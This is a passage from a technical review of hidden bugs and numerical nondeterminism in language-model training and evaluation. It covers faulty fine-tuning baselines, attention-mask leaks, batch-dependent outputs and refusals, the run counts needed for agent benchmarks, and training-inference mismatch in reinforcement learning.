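SRFT's baseline was weak because SRFT fine-tuned it with a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced this baseline in verl, it scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 under LUFFY's settings. The poorly chosen settings thus lowered the score almost as much as the two bugs together. Limozin and colleagues could not check the exact fine-tuning setup for ReLIFT and HPT, and assumed that it had the same faults.

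The new results also don't show whether mixed-policy training could improve a model that has already been fine-tuned correctly. None of the five papers tested this, because they proposed their methods as replacements for the two-stage recipe.

None of the criticized teams appears to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to one is *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has an author with the same name as SRFT's first author, Yuqian Fu. It cites the correction and accepts that a carefully controlled two-stage recipe "remains a strong baseline".

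Other researchers have continued to use the old numbers. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a new mixed-policy method that scores 49.1 on the six mathematics tests, and calls it the state of the art among such methods. Its baselines, 44.1 for fine-tuning and 48.2 for the two-stage recipe, match LUFFY's published figures to the decimal on every test. The paper does not cite the correction, in which fine-tuning alone scores 52.2.

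The old baseline also led Zhong and colleagues to a doubtful explanation. Their two-stage model averages only 44.8 on the three general tests, and they attribute this low score to overfitting during fine-tuning. Limozin and colleagues' correct version scores 59.9 on the same tests, slightly above the new method's 59.0. If overfitting were a general weakness of the two-stage recipe, the correct version should have overfitted too.

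These bugs are easy to check for. *CroCo* checked its own configuration and found that neither bug applied, because its optimizer stayed on the GPU and its version of Transformers already included the fix.

### Where the answer starts and stops

A chat template adds markers to a conversation to show where each question and answer begins and ends. The loss mask relies on these markers, and a one-token error can matter. If the mask excludes the marker that ends an answer from the loss, the model learns to write answers but not to stop. During a test it may continue until it reaches the length limit, and the grader may find no final answer to score.

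The template must also be the same in text generation as in training. In Limozin and colleagues' template, the prompt ends with a marker that opens the model's reasoning. The loss mask excludes this marker along with the rest of the prompt, so the model never learns to write it. If a serving engine used a template without the marker, the model would start from a sequence it had not seen in training.

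Template problems can also be a symptom of another bug. The LUFFY team reported that Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the long instructions in the template they used for Qwen. They gave it a simplified template, and later teams did the same. Limozin and colleagues found that, after correct fine-tuning, Llama followed the full template without difficulty and scored 33.9 on the five mathematics tests. In their reruns with the full template, LUFFY scored 14.4 and ReLIFT 15.6.

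They suggest that the supposed limitation of Llama came from the faulty fine-tuning. This is plausible, but they did not report fine-tuning Llama with the bugs and the full template, which would have tested it directly. They also did not compare the two templates on the same correctly trained model, so the effect of the template alone is unknown.

Zhong and colleagues report a collapse in performance that looks more like a formatting failure. After LUFFY training, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B scored 2.7% on ARC-Challenge and 1.0% on GPQA. These multiple-choice tests usually have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The same model scored 60.7% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. A model that had only lost its knowledge should still do about as well as guessing, so it is more likely that the grader could not find or read most of its answers. The low scores pulled LUFFY's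 average on the general tests down to 21.5, compared with 63.8 for the new method.

### Reading the wrong tokens

The most serious attention mask fault lets a position read later tokens. This lowers the loss on existing text but does not help the model write new text, because the later tokens do not exist yet. A developer could therefore choose the faulty version of a model because it has the lower loss.

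To process a text of 10 tokens together with one of 50, a program may pad the shorter one with 40 meaningless tokens. If the mask does not exclude them, the result for the shorter text depends on the length of the longer one. Packing several documents into one sequence can avoid padding, but the mask then has to separate them. Otherwise, if a recipe follows a legal contract, the model can use the contract to predict the recipe and learn false connections between the two.

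A correct mask can still leak information about later tokens if the program applies it at the wrong step. Suppose that, without a mask, a position would give attention weights of 0.1 to each of two earlier tokens and 0.8 to a later one. The program should remove the later token before it computes the weights, so that the earlier tokens get 0.5 each. If it computes the weights first and then sets the 0.8 to zero, the earlier tokens keep their weights of 0.1. A different later token might have left them with 0.4 each, so the position's output still depends on the later token through the size of the other weights.

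*Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) covers 555 faults from 96 projects, reported between 2021 and 2024 on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forums. It classifies 292 of them as specific to attention. Among those, masking was the largest category, with 73 faults (25%). Errors in constructing the mask were also the most common root cause.

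Of the 292 attention faults, 64% caused an obvious symptom such as a crash. Another 22% were silent, and 14% appeared only after long use or under rare conditions. The true share of silent faults is probably higher because this sample, like the compiler bug sample, leaves out faults that nobody noticed.

### Changing the last token

*The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model reads ahead by running it on two texts that differ only in the last token. If the model cannot read later tokens, its internal results at all earlier positions must be the same, a property the researchers call prefix invariance. The test reports the first layer at which these results differ. In correct implementations, the difference was usually exactly zero, because the computer does the same arithmetic on the same numbers both times.

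Kim and colleagues developed the test after finding three such leaks in their own code. In one, two pieces of code each shifted the text by one position to align each prediction with the next token. Either shift alone would have been correct, but together they exposed a future token.

In a check on 192 artificial leaks added to eight public models, the test identified the correct layer every time. Inspecting the attention masks found none of the leaks, because the masks were still correct and the leaks were in what the layers did with their results. A simpler version of the test that compares only the final outputs also detected every leak it was tried on, but it could not locate them.

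Masks are even less informative for models with state-space layers, which have no attention mask. A state-space layer processes the text in order and keeps a summary of what came before, called the state. To run faster, programs split the text into chunks, process the chunks in parallel and then pass the summaries from one chunk to the next.

Kim and colleagues found an error in the Transformers code for this last step in two released models, Zyphra's Zamba2-1.2B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B, which combine state-space layers with attention. The code uses a table of weights in which $w_{ij}$ is the contribution of chunk $j$ to chunk $i$, and is zero when $j$ comes after $i$. To find what chunk $i$ receives, the code should have added the contributions over $j$, but it added them over $i$. The zeros then blocked the wrong contributions, so a chunk could receive information from later in the text.

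The first chunk was unaffected because its incoming summary is always zero. In Zamba2, which uses chunks of 256 tokens, changing the token at position 400 altered outputs from position 256 onwards, by up to 0.011. In Nemotron-H, which uses chunks of 128, changing the last token had no effect on earlier positions in texts of up to 128 tokens, but in a text of 192 tokens it changed some internal results by 0.74. After Kim and colleagues corrected the faulty lines, the difference at earlier positions was exactly zero in both models.

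The leaks in the two models count as one bug because both models contain the same three lines of code. Kim and colleagues compared six implementations of this calculation before running them and correctly predicted that only these two would leak.

The effect on published results is unclear. The faulty code runs when a user has not installed the optional fast kernels, for instance on an ordinary CPU. Kim and colleagues could not test the fast kernels, and they did not measure whether any benchmark score changed. A model trained with a leak can learn to exploit it, but the extra information is unfamiliar to a model trained without one and could make its predictions worse.

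The test can also pass a model that has a leak. Kim and colleagues first used texts of 48 tokens, which were too short to reach a second chunk in either model. If they had kept to that length, Zamba2 would have passed. Three Falcon-H1 models also showed no difference at any layer, even with artificial leaks, because the models as loaded on that computer gave the same output for every input. A result of zero is therefore meaningful only if a deliberate leak produces a difference in the same loaded model.

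Rounding can also produce small differences that look like leaks. Two other models, from the Jamba and Granite families, showed differences of about 0.00001, which could have been a weak leak or rounding. To find out which, Kim and colleagues added noise of increasing size to a later token. As the noise grew from 0.0001 to 1, the effect on earlier positions in Zamba2 rose about 300-fold. In Jamba and Granite, the effect never exceeded 0.00002, so the researchers attributed those differences to rounding.

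## Why the same input gives different outputs

Rounding can change a model's answer even when every kernel works as designed. Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. At that setting, the serving engine should always choose the most probable token and so produce the same text every time. Instead, it produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

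All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts diverged again later, which produced the other versions.

### From server load to a different answer

A serving engine processes many requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums by itself. If the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each long sum among several cores and adds the partial results. The two methods group the additions differently, so rounding can make their results differ in the last digits.

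The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result can depend on which or how many other requests share its batch. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores at different times, even though no information passes between requests.

Load can also affect the result less directly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the engine chooses the kernel and its settings based on the number of tokens in the batch. The engine may also process a prompt in pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request, and either can regroup the sums in attention.

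These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report a model giving "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, a lead of 0.01 percentage points is enough to determine the word and therefore the rest of the answer.

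Long answers are more likely to change because they contain more near-ties. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, about 10% of 1,000-token answers would change, and 63% of 10,000-token answers would. Yuan and colleagues tested a reasoning model on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, more than 90% of its answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems diverged, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 1 percentage point. On a competition with only 30 problems, where each problem is worth 3.3 points, it was 9 points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

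Xin and colleagues measured the effect of load alone. They gave two models GSM8K's 1,319 school math problems at temperature zero, with 8 requests at a time, then 64, then all at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. The changes largely cancelled out, so accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for Qwen and between 94.6% and 94.9% for Llama.

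### The older explanation

Engineers have often blamed concurrency for these differences, an explanation that Thinking Machines disputes. A GPU's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order of the additions changes from run to run, and so do the last digits of the total. Yuan and colleagues explain nondeterminism this way, and Thinking Machines quotes their passage in its rebuttal.

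Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The cores ran concurrently, but the kernel combined their partial sums in a fixed order. According to Thinking Machines, the kernels a language model uses to generate text normally contain no atomic adds, because avoiding them barely reduces performance. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore return the same outputs.

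A researcher can test whether concurrency or batch size causes the variation by repeating a prompt on an otherwise idle machine. If concurrency were the cause, the text could vary even there, but if batch size is the cause, the text will stay the same until the load changes.

Later tests mostly support Thinking Machines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results as long as the hardware, software, number format and division of work among chips stayed the same. The exceptions were a few kernels that do use atomic operations, all for quantized models (models stored in fewer bits). *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports another exception on NVIDIA's GH200 chips, where an immediate rerun matched exactly at only 30% of text positions, even with PyTorch's deterministic mode on. The cause was an attention kernel in NVIDIA's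 cuDNN library, and switching it off made reruns identical.

Yuan and colleagues' measurements don't depend on their explanation, since they changed the batch size and the hardware deliberately.

### The cost of identical outputs

To make a kernel batch-invariant, a programmer has to keep the order of its additions the same whatever the batch size. Suppose attention must combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens. A fast kernel might split them into four parts of 250 when four cores are free, and into two parts of 500 when fewer are. Thinking Machines' kernel always splits them into three parts of 256 and one of 232. When every kernel was batch-invariant, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

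The fixed order is slower because it can't adapt to the load. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones. Thinking Machines then improved the attention kernel, which cut the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds.

The serving engines vLLM and SGLang now offer deterministic modes based on the same idea. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if even one request in a batch needs a reproducible answer, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, which cut its throughput by 56% in one test.

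Newer methods add much less running time. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant individually, and that outputs vary because the engine switches between kernels. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels but fixes the few values that the engine uses to choose among them, which adds 4% to 17% to the running time. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the batch shape constant, which adds 5% to 7%. DeepSeek-V4's developers built batch-invariant kernels for both training and text generation, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "minimal performance overhead". The developers wanted these kernels partly for debugging and partly because, in reinforcement learning, numerical differences make the model that writes the answers behave differently from the one being trained.

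Researchers who test a model through a company's service usually do not have this option. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. The paper also says that hosted services do not guarantee determinism.

Batch invariance keeps the order of addition the same, but it does not make the arithmetic more accurate. A kernel with a bug can still return the same wrong result every time.

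### How much agents' scores vary

Small differences can grow larger when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. The study combined three models, two agent programs (the software that lets a model run commands) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

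The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 31.4%, but a team that ran it only once could have reported a score as low as 28.8% or as high as 32.4%. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

A test with 500 tasks can be expected to produce noise of this size. If an agent got the same result every time on 300 of them and had a 50% chance of solving each of the other 200, its score would have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The variation comes from random sampling, the serving engine and the environment, where a time or memory limit can determine whether an attempt succeeds.

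Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. For one agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

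Temperature zero can also change what a test measures. Evan Miller, whom *GYROval* quotes, warns that it may reduce noise only by introducing bias. A model that answers a question correctly in 60% of samples at a normal temperature would score close to 100% on it at temperature zero. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the score fell instead, from an average of 31.4% at the agent's recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero.

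### How many runs a two-point gain needs

Developers often report gains of two or three points from one run of each agent. Suppose two agents are equally good and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.5 \approx 2.1$ points. One agent will lead by at least two points in about 35% of such comparisons, and by at least three points in about 16%.

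A real gain is also easy to miss. An agent that is truly two points better than another will still score lower in about 17% of single-run comparisons.

To find how many runs are enough, Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of runs of each agent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference. The two $z$ values set how often the researcher is willing to be wrong. For a 5% chance of announcing a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does, they are 1.96 and 0.84. With $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\Delta = 2$,

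$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.80 \times 1.5}{2}\right)^2 \approx 8.8,$$

so each agent needs nine runs, or 9,000 attempts for the two together.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, the scores are roughly normally distributed, and both agents have the same, known standard deviation. A team that must estimate the standard deviation from its own runs needs about ten runs instead of nine. The result also applies only to these 500 tasks. To show that one agent is better at software work in general, the team would also have to account for variation due to the choice of tasks.

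The number of runs depends strongly on the size of the difference and on the noise:

| True difference | Runs per agent if σ = 0.7 | If σ = 1.5 | If σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The noise is larger when the method being tested is itself random. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that improve an agent by repeatedly rewriting its prompts, stored skills or other instructions. Each run produces a different agent. The typical standard deviation for a method run once and tested once was 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

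Zeng and colleagues also collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods. In the median result, the new method led its strongest competitor by 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run of the method. Reliably detecting a true lead of 3.4 points would take about 5 runs of each method on the least noisy benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. In a simulation of the usual practice on Terminal-Bench, the best of four methods ranked first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

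### Refusals that depend on the batch

If batch size can change a mathematics answer, it might also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this by giving small models the same prompts at temperature zero under different batch conditions. The prompts included harmful requests and questions designed to reveal bias, with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as controls. A batch effect that changed answers to the control questions equally often would not be specific to safety.

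In a first study of three models, an automatic grader changed its verdict on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the controls. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. This lowered the estimated rate of real changes to about 0.16%, but that estimate rests on one reviewer's judgement.

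In a larger study of 15 models, safety and control answers flipped about equally often, so the apparent concentration on safety prompts disappeared. The flip rate for safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. More flips went from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). The models whose wording changed most with batch size also had the most refusal flips.

In another study, Kadadekar varied which other requests were in the batch and found no overall effect on safety. However, the study could only have detected a change of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases. Of the 31 answers that flipped between safe and unsafe, 28 became unsafe, but that is a small sample, and the 15-model study found the opposite tendency.

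In the final study, Kadadekar tested the mechanism by using vLLM to rerun 55 cases that had flipped before. With the standard kernels, 22 flipped again, but with batch-invariant kernels none did and no output text changed. The models, prompts and hardware were the same, so batch-dependent arithmetic almost certainly caused those 22 flips. Kadadekar chose only cases that had already flipped, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often flips occur.

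These studies show that a model can refuse a harmful request in one batch and answer it in another. They do not show that batching makes models less safe on average, though they can't rule out a small effect, and they do not cover large models. If 0.16% of answers flip, a safety test with 500 prompts would contain about one flipped answer, too few to affect most conclusions. But one flip from refusal to answer is enough to refute a claim that a model never answers a certain kind of request.

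Batch-invariant kernels make a model respond to a given request the same way each time, but they do not make it safer, because it may consistently answer a harmful request.

Ordinary sampling changes refusals much more often. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters run at temperature 1, refusal decisions flipped between random seeds at an average rate of 19.4%. A researcher can detect this instability by sending the same prompt several times.

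### What repetition can't average out

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the errors that vary between them. If a heavily loaded server lowers a method's score by 1 point, the average of 100 runs on that server will still be about 1 point too low. If the team tested a competing method on a lightly loaded server, more runs would make the team more confident in a comparison that is off by about a point.

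*Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once and refine them over several steps. Ten identical runs gave exactly the same results, so repeating the test would have revealed no noise. But a different number format or type of GPU changed whether the answer was right on 0.5% to 2.5% of multiple-choice questions and 3% to 10% of programming tasks. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

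Rounding alone seems to shift average scores very little. In Xin and colleagues' GSM8K test, accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points between the three loads, well within the margin of error. The risk is greater for conclusions about individual answers, such as a list of the tasks a model can solve or the prompts it refuses.

Real bugs can also depend on load, and they can change outputs much more. The compiler bug that made Claude drop its most probable token appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a team could have repeated an evaluation many times at another batch size without seeing it.

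To find such effects, a researcher has to vary the load and compare the answers prompt by prompt, as Kadadekar did. With standard kernels, some answers will differ because of harmless rounding, which makes a bug hard to recognize. With batch-invariant kernels on unchanged hardware and software, the answers at temperature zero should be identical, so any difference is a reason to look for a fault.

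## When the model that generates differs from the model that learns

Rounding errors rarely change a benchmark average by more than a fraction of a point, but in reinforcement learning they can ruin a model. The model trains on text it generates, so an error in one update changes the text used for the next, and errors can build up over hundreds of updates.

Most training programs use one engine to generate answers and another to compute gradients. Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang specialize in generating one token at a time for many requests at once. To compute a gradient, a program can process every position of the finished answer in parallel, but it must keep the intermediate results and spread the model over many chips. Libraries such as FSDP and Megatron do this well but would generate answers far too slowly.

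The serving engine and the training engine load the same parameters but use different kernels, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. This difference is called the training-inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. At temperature zero, the serving engine wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". Given the same text up to "states", the training engine's most probable next token was a colon with a line break, not "that".

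### An update that only looks on-policy

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the training engine gives to an answer $y$, $\mu(y)$ the probability that the serving engine gives it, and $R(y)$ its reward. Training should increase the average reward $J = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y).$$

This is the policy gradient. It is an average over answers drawn from $\pi$, so a program can estimate it by sampling answers and averaging $R(y) \nabla \log \pi(y)$. Training is on-policy if the program updates the same model that writes the answers.

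But the answers come from the serving engine, so the program actually estimates

$$\sum_y \mu(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y),$$

which is generally a different quantity unless $\mu = \pi$. The update is then off-policy. Multiplying each term by the ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ restores the correct gradient, a technique known as importance sampling.

Suppose a question has one right answer with reward 1 and one wrong answer with reward 0. The training engine gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, and the serving engine gives it 0.6. If the model's only parameter is the difference between the two answers' scores, $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5 for the right answer. The correct gradient is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, but sampling from the serving engine gives 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.30. Multiplying by the probability ratio, 0.5/0.6, brings it back to 0.25.

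GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question, already contains a probability ratio. However, that ratio compares the training engine after an update with the training engine before it. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the full ratio for each token into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{engine mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

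GRPO measures and limits only staleness, which arises when a program makes several updates from one batch of answers. Before the first update, the staleness factor is exactly 1, so training looks on-policy however much the generation and training engines differ.

Small gaps matter because the per-token probability ratios multiply across an answer. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, the total gap over 5,000 tokens is 5 and the ratio for the whole answer is $e^5 \approx 148$. If the direction were random, the gaps would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about $0.001 \times \sqrt{5000} \approx 0.07$ and a ratio of about 1.07.

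Real gaps do have a systematic part. The serving engine chooses the tokens, so it tends to choose ones it gives a higher probability than the training engine does. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured an average log-probability gap of 0.00065 per token in a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged about 5,600 tokens. That adds up to 3.7 per answer, so the serving engine typically gave its own answers about 39 times the probability the training engine did.

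Such ratios make exact importance sampling unreliable. The ratios $\pi/\mu$ must average 1 over everything the serving engine could generate, so if most are near 1/39, a few rare answers must have very large ratios, and one of these can dominate an update. Researchers therefore cap large ratios or discard the tokens or answers that have them. Both methods make updates less noisy but reintroduce some bias.

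### Switching to FP16

In October 2025, Qi, Liu and colleagues argued in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the low precision of BF16 is the root cause of the mismatch. They built a test from 1,460 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B could already solve in 20% to 80% of attempts, so any sound algorithm should bring training accuracy close to 100%.

Training in BF16 was usually unstable. GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping each token's ratio raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole answer, lasted longer even though it doesn't use the serving engine's probabilities. Only GRPO that discarded answers whose whole-answer ratio exceeded a limit remained stable. It learned slowly and reached 95%.

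With both engines in FP16, training accuracy reached 99%. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 39%, compared with 34% for the stable BF16 run. Even the plain policy gradient with exact importance sampling beat every BF16 method.

FP16 reduced the mismatch, measured over whole answers, by a factor of about 24. The untrained model was not noticeably better at mathematics in FP16, so the gain came from the training. BF16 training also became stable when the serving engine used FP32, but generation then took nearly three times as long.

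FP16 has a narrow range, so small gradients can round to zero. The usual remedy, which standard libraries apply automatically, is to multiply the loss by a large factor and divide the gradients by the same factor before the update. Qi and colleagues also found FP16 more stable for a 14-billion-parameter model and a different model family, but they warn that very large models could exceed its range.

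A later experiment contradicts the claim that precision is the root cause. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on about 13,000 mathematics problems, and an FP16 run collapsed much as the BF16 runs had. Reducing the learning rate after answers suddenly became longer stabilized training in both formats. In their BF16 runs, the average answer length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, before the 4-billion-parameter model collapsed near step 300.

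The researchers prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the answer length, so it can be much larger for longer answers. They also find that smaller updates kept the mismatch low without a change in number format. They suggest that training can move the parameters into regions where the model is more sensitive to rounding. This would explain why a run can be stable for hundreds of steps before it fails, but they did not test the idea directly.

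### Where the rounding happens

Two engines can both use BF16 and still round at different points. Ke and colleagues varied only whether each engine used a compiler. Training was stable when both or neither did, but when only one did, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The default setup, a compiled vLLM with an uncompiled Hugging Face model, is one of the unstable combinations.

The compiler changes the result by merging operations. A merged kernel can keep an intermediate result in FP32 and round only the final result to BF16, whereas separate kernels round both. Suppose one operation adds 1 to 256 and the next subtracts 256. The merged kernel returns 1, but the separate kernels return 0 because BF16 rounds 257 to 256.

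In Qwen models, Ke and colleagues found three places where vLLM merged operations that the training code kept separate. One was the rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key. Keeping the embedding's intermediate results in FP32 during training prevented the collapse in all four models they tried and added at most about 2% to training computation time.

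This fix reduced the average gap per token by only 22%, 3% and 9% in the three models measured. In Qwen3-1.7B, a 3% smaller gap was enough to separate a stable run from a collapse. The average gap seems to be a poor predictor of whether a run will be stable, perhaps because errors in some places distort the updates more than errors in others.

Extra precision can also make the mismatch worse. Using FP32 only in the activation function did so in two of the three models. Turning off the compiler in vLLM, by contrast, restored stability without extra precision in training. Agreement between the engines mattered more than the accuracy of either one, at least for these Qwen-family models on mathematics.

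### Why expert routing magnifies the difference

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router that scores them and uses only the top few for each token. If two experts nearly tie for the last place, a tiny rounding difference can make the generation and training engines choose different ones. The token then passes through different parameters, so its output can change much more than it would from rounding alone.

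*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how often the router chooses different experts in training and inference. The researchers generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, then processed the same text in Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The average gap between the two engines was about 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in Qwen3-30B-A3B as in Qwen3-8B.

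To fix this, they recorded the serving engine's choice of experts and made the training engine use the same ones. This routing replay halved the gap to 0.00075 and slowed training by about 3%. Three of their mathematics runs with one update per batch collapsed without it, but none collapsed with it.

FP16 reduces rounding errors, but the two engines can still choose different experts. That may be why *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no benefit from FP16 in three mixture-of-experts models. The models' average scores were 31.0, 36.1 and 68.5 with FP16, and 31.0, 35.8 and 68.3 with no correction. Qi and colleagues had found a clear benefit for a model of this type, so the effect must depend on other details of the training.

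Reducing the mismatch doesn't always improve the result. In *Relax* (2026), routing replay reduced it by about 38%, but the reward curve was the same with and without replay.

### Training with identical numerics

Thinking Machines tested directly whether the mismatch causes collapse by removing it completely. It combined its batch-invariant kernels with training code that gave bit-for-bit the same probabilities, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in three ways. With ordinary numerics and no correction, the loss spiked around step 318 and the reward collapsed. With identical numerics, the gap between the engines was exactly zero and training went smoothly. Importance sampling also kept training smooth despite a gap of around 0.001, so exact agreement was sufficient for stability in this experiment but not necessary.

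A larger set of experiments used VeXact, a serving engine that shares its kernels with the training code. VeXact's developers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a simple policy gradient, which has no clipping to hide the effect of the mismatch. With vLLM, the average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29% to 7%. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and accuracy to 53%.

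They also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93 and training was stable across three random seeds. In the usual setup, where the training engine recalculates the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps and eventually to almost zero. The standard measure of how far each update moves the model still looked normal for the first 700 steps, because it compares the training engine with itself and does not include the difference between the engines.

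The mismatch also made individual updates less effective. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction (for example, falling when the token came from a better-than-average answer), compared with none when using VeXact.

### Comparisons that changed

A method that prevents collapse in BF16 may be a better learning algorithm, or it may only be compensating for numerical error. Ma and colleagues compared several methods with and without routing replay. These are average scores on four mathematics tests:

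| Model and training | Methods compared | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, eight updates per batch | GSPO vs GRPO | 66.8 vs 48.8 | 69.0 vs 68.1 |
| Fine-tuned model, one update per batch | GRPO with capped ratios vs GRPO | 66.2 vs 62.2 | 70.1 vs 71.8 |
| Base model, one update per batch | GRPO with capped ratios vs GRPO | 69.2 vs 61.7 | 69.2 vs 70.7 |

GSPO's lead shrank from 18 points to 1. Capping the ratios had raised scores by 4.0 and 7.5 points, but with routing replay it lowered them by about 1.6. Each score is a run's best, with no estimate of the variation between runs, so the small reversals could be noise. The 17-point drop in GSPO's lead is much less likely to be due to chance.

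Replay also fixes the choice of experts across the eight updates in the GSPO comparison, so part of GSPO's original advantage may have come from handling staleness. With one update per batch, there is no staleness, so the comparisons of capped ratios are a cleaner test of engine mismatch.

Qi and colleagues saw a similar change without routing replay. Algorithms that had differed widely in BF16 became "almost indistinguishable" in FP16. (Before making their comparisons, they also had to fix an ordinary bug in one framework's version of GRPO.)

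Even the ranking of the corrections depends on the experiment. Capping each token's ratio did not prevent collapse in Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, but it was the only one of several corrections that prevented it in Zhang and colleagues' runs. An experiment that tests a new algorithm with a single pair of engines could therefore be measuring how well the algorithm suits those engines.

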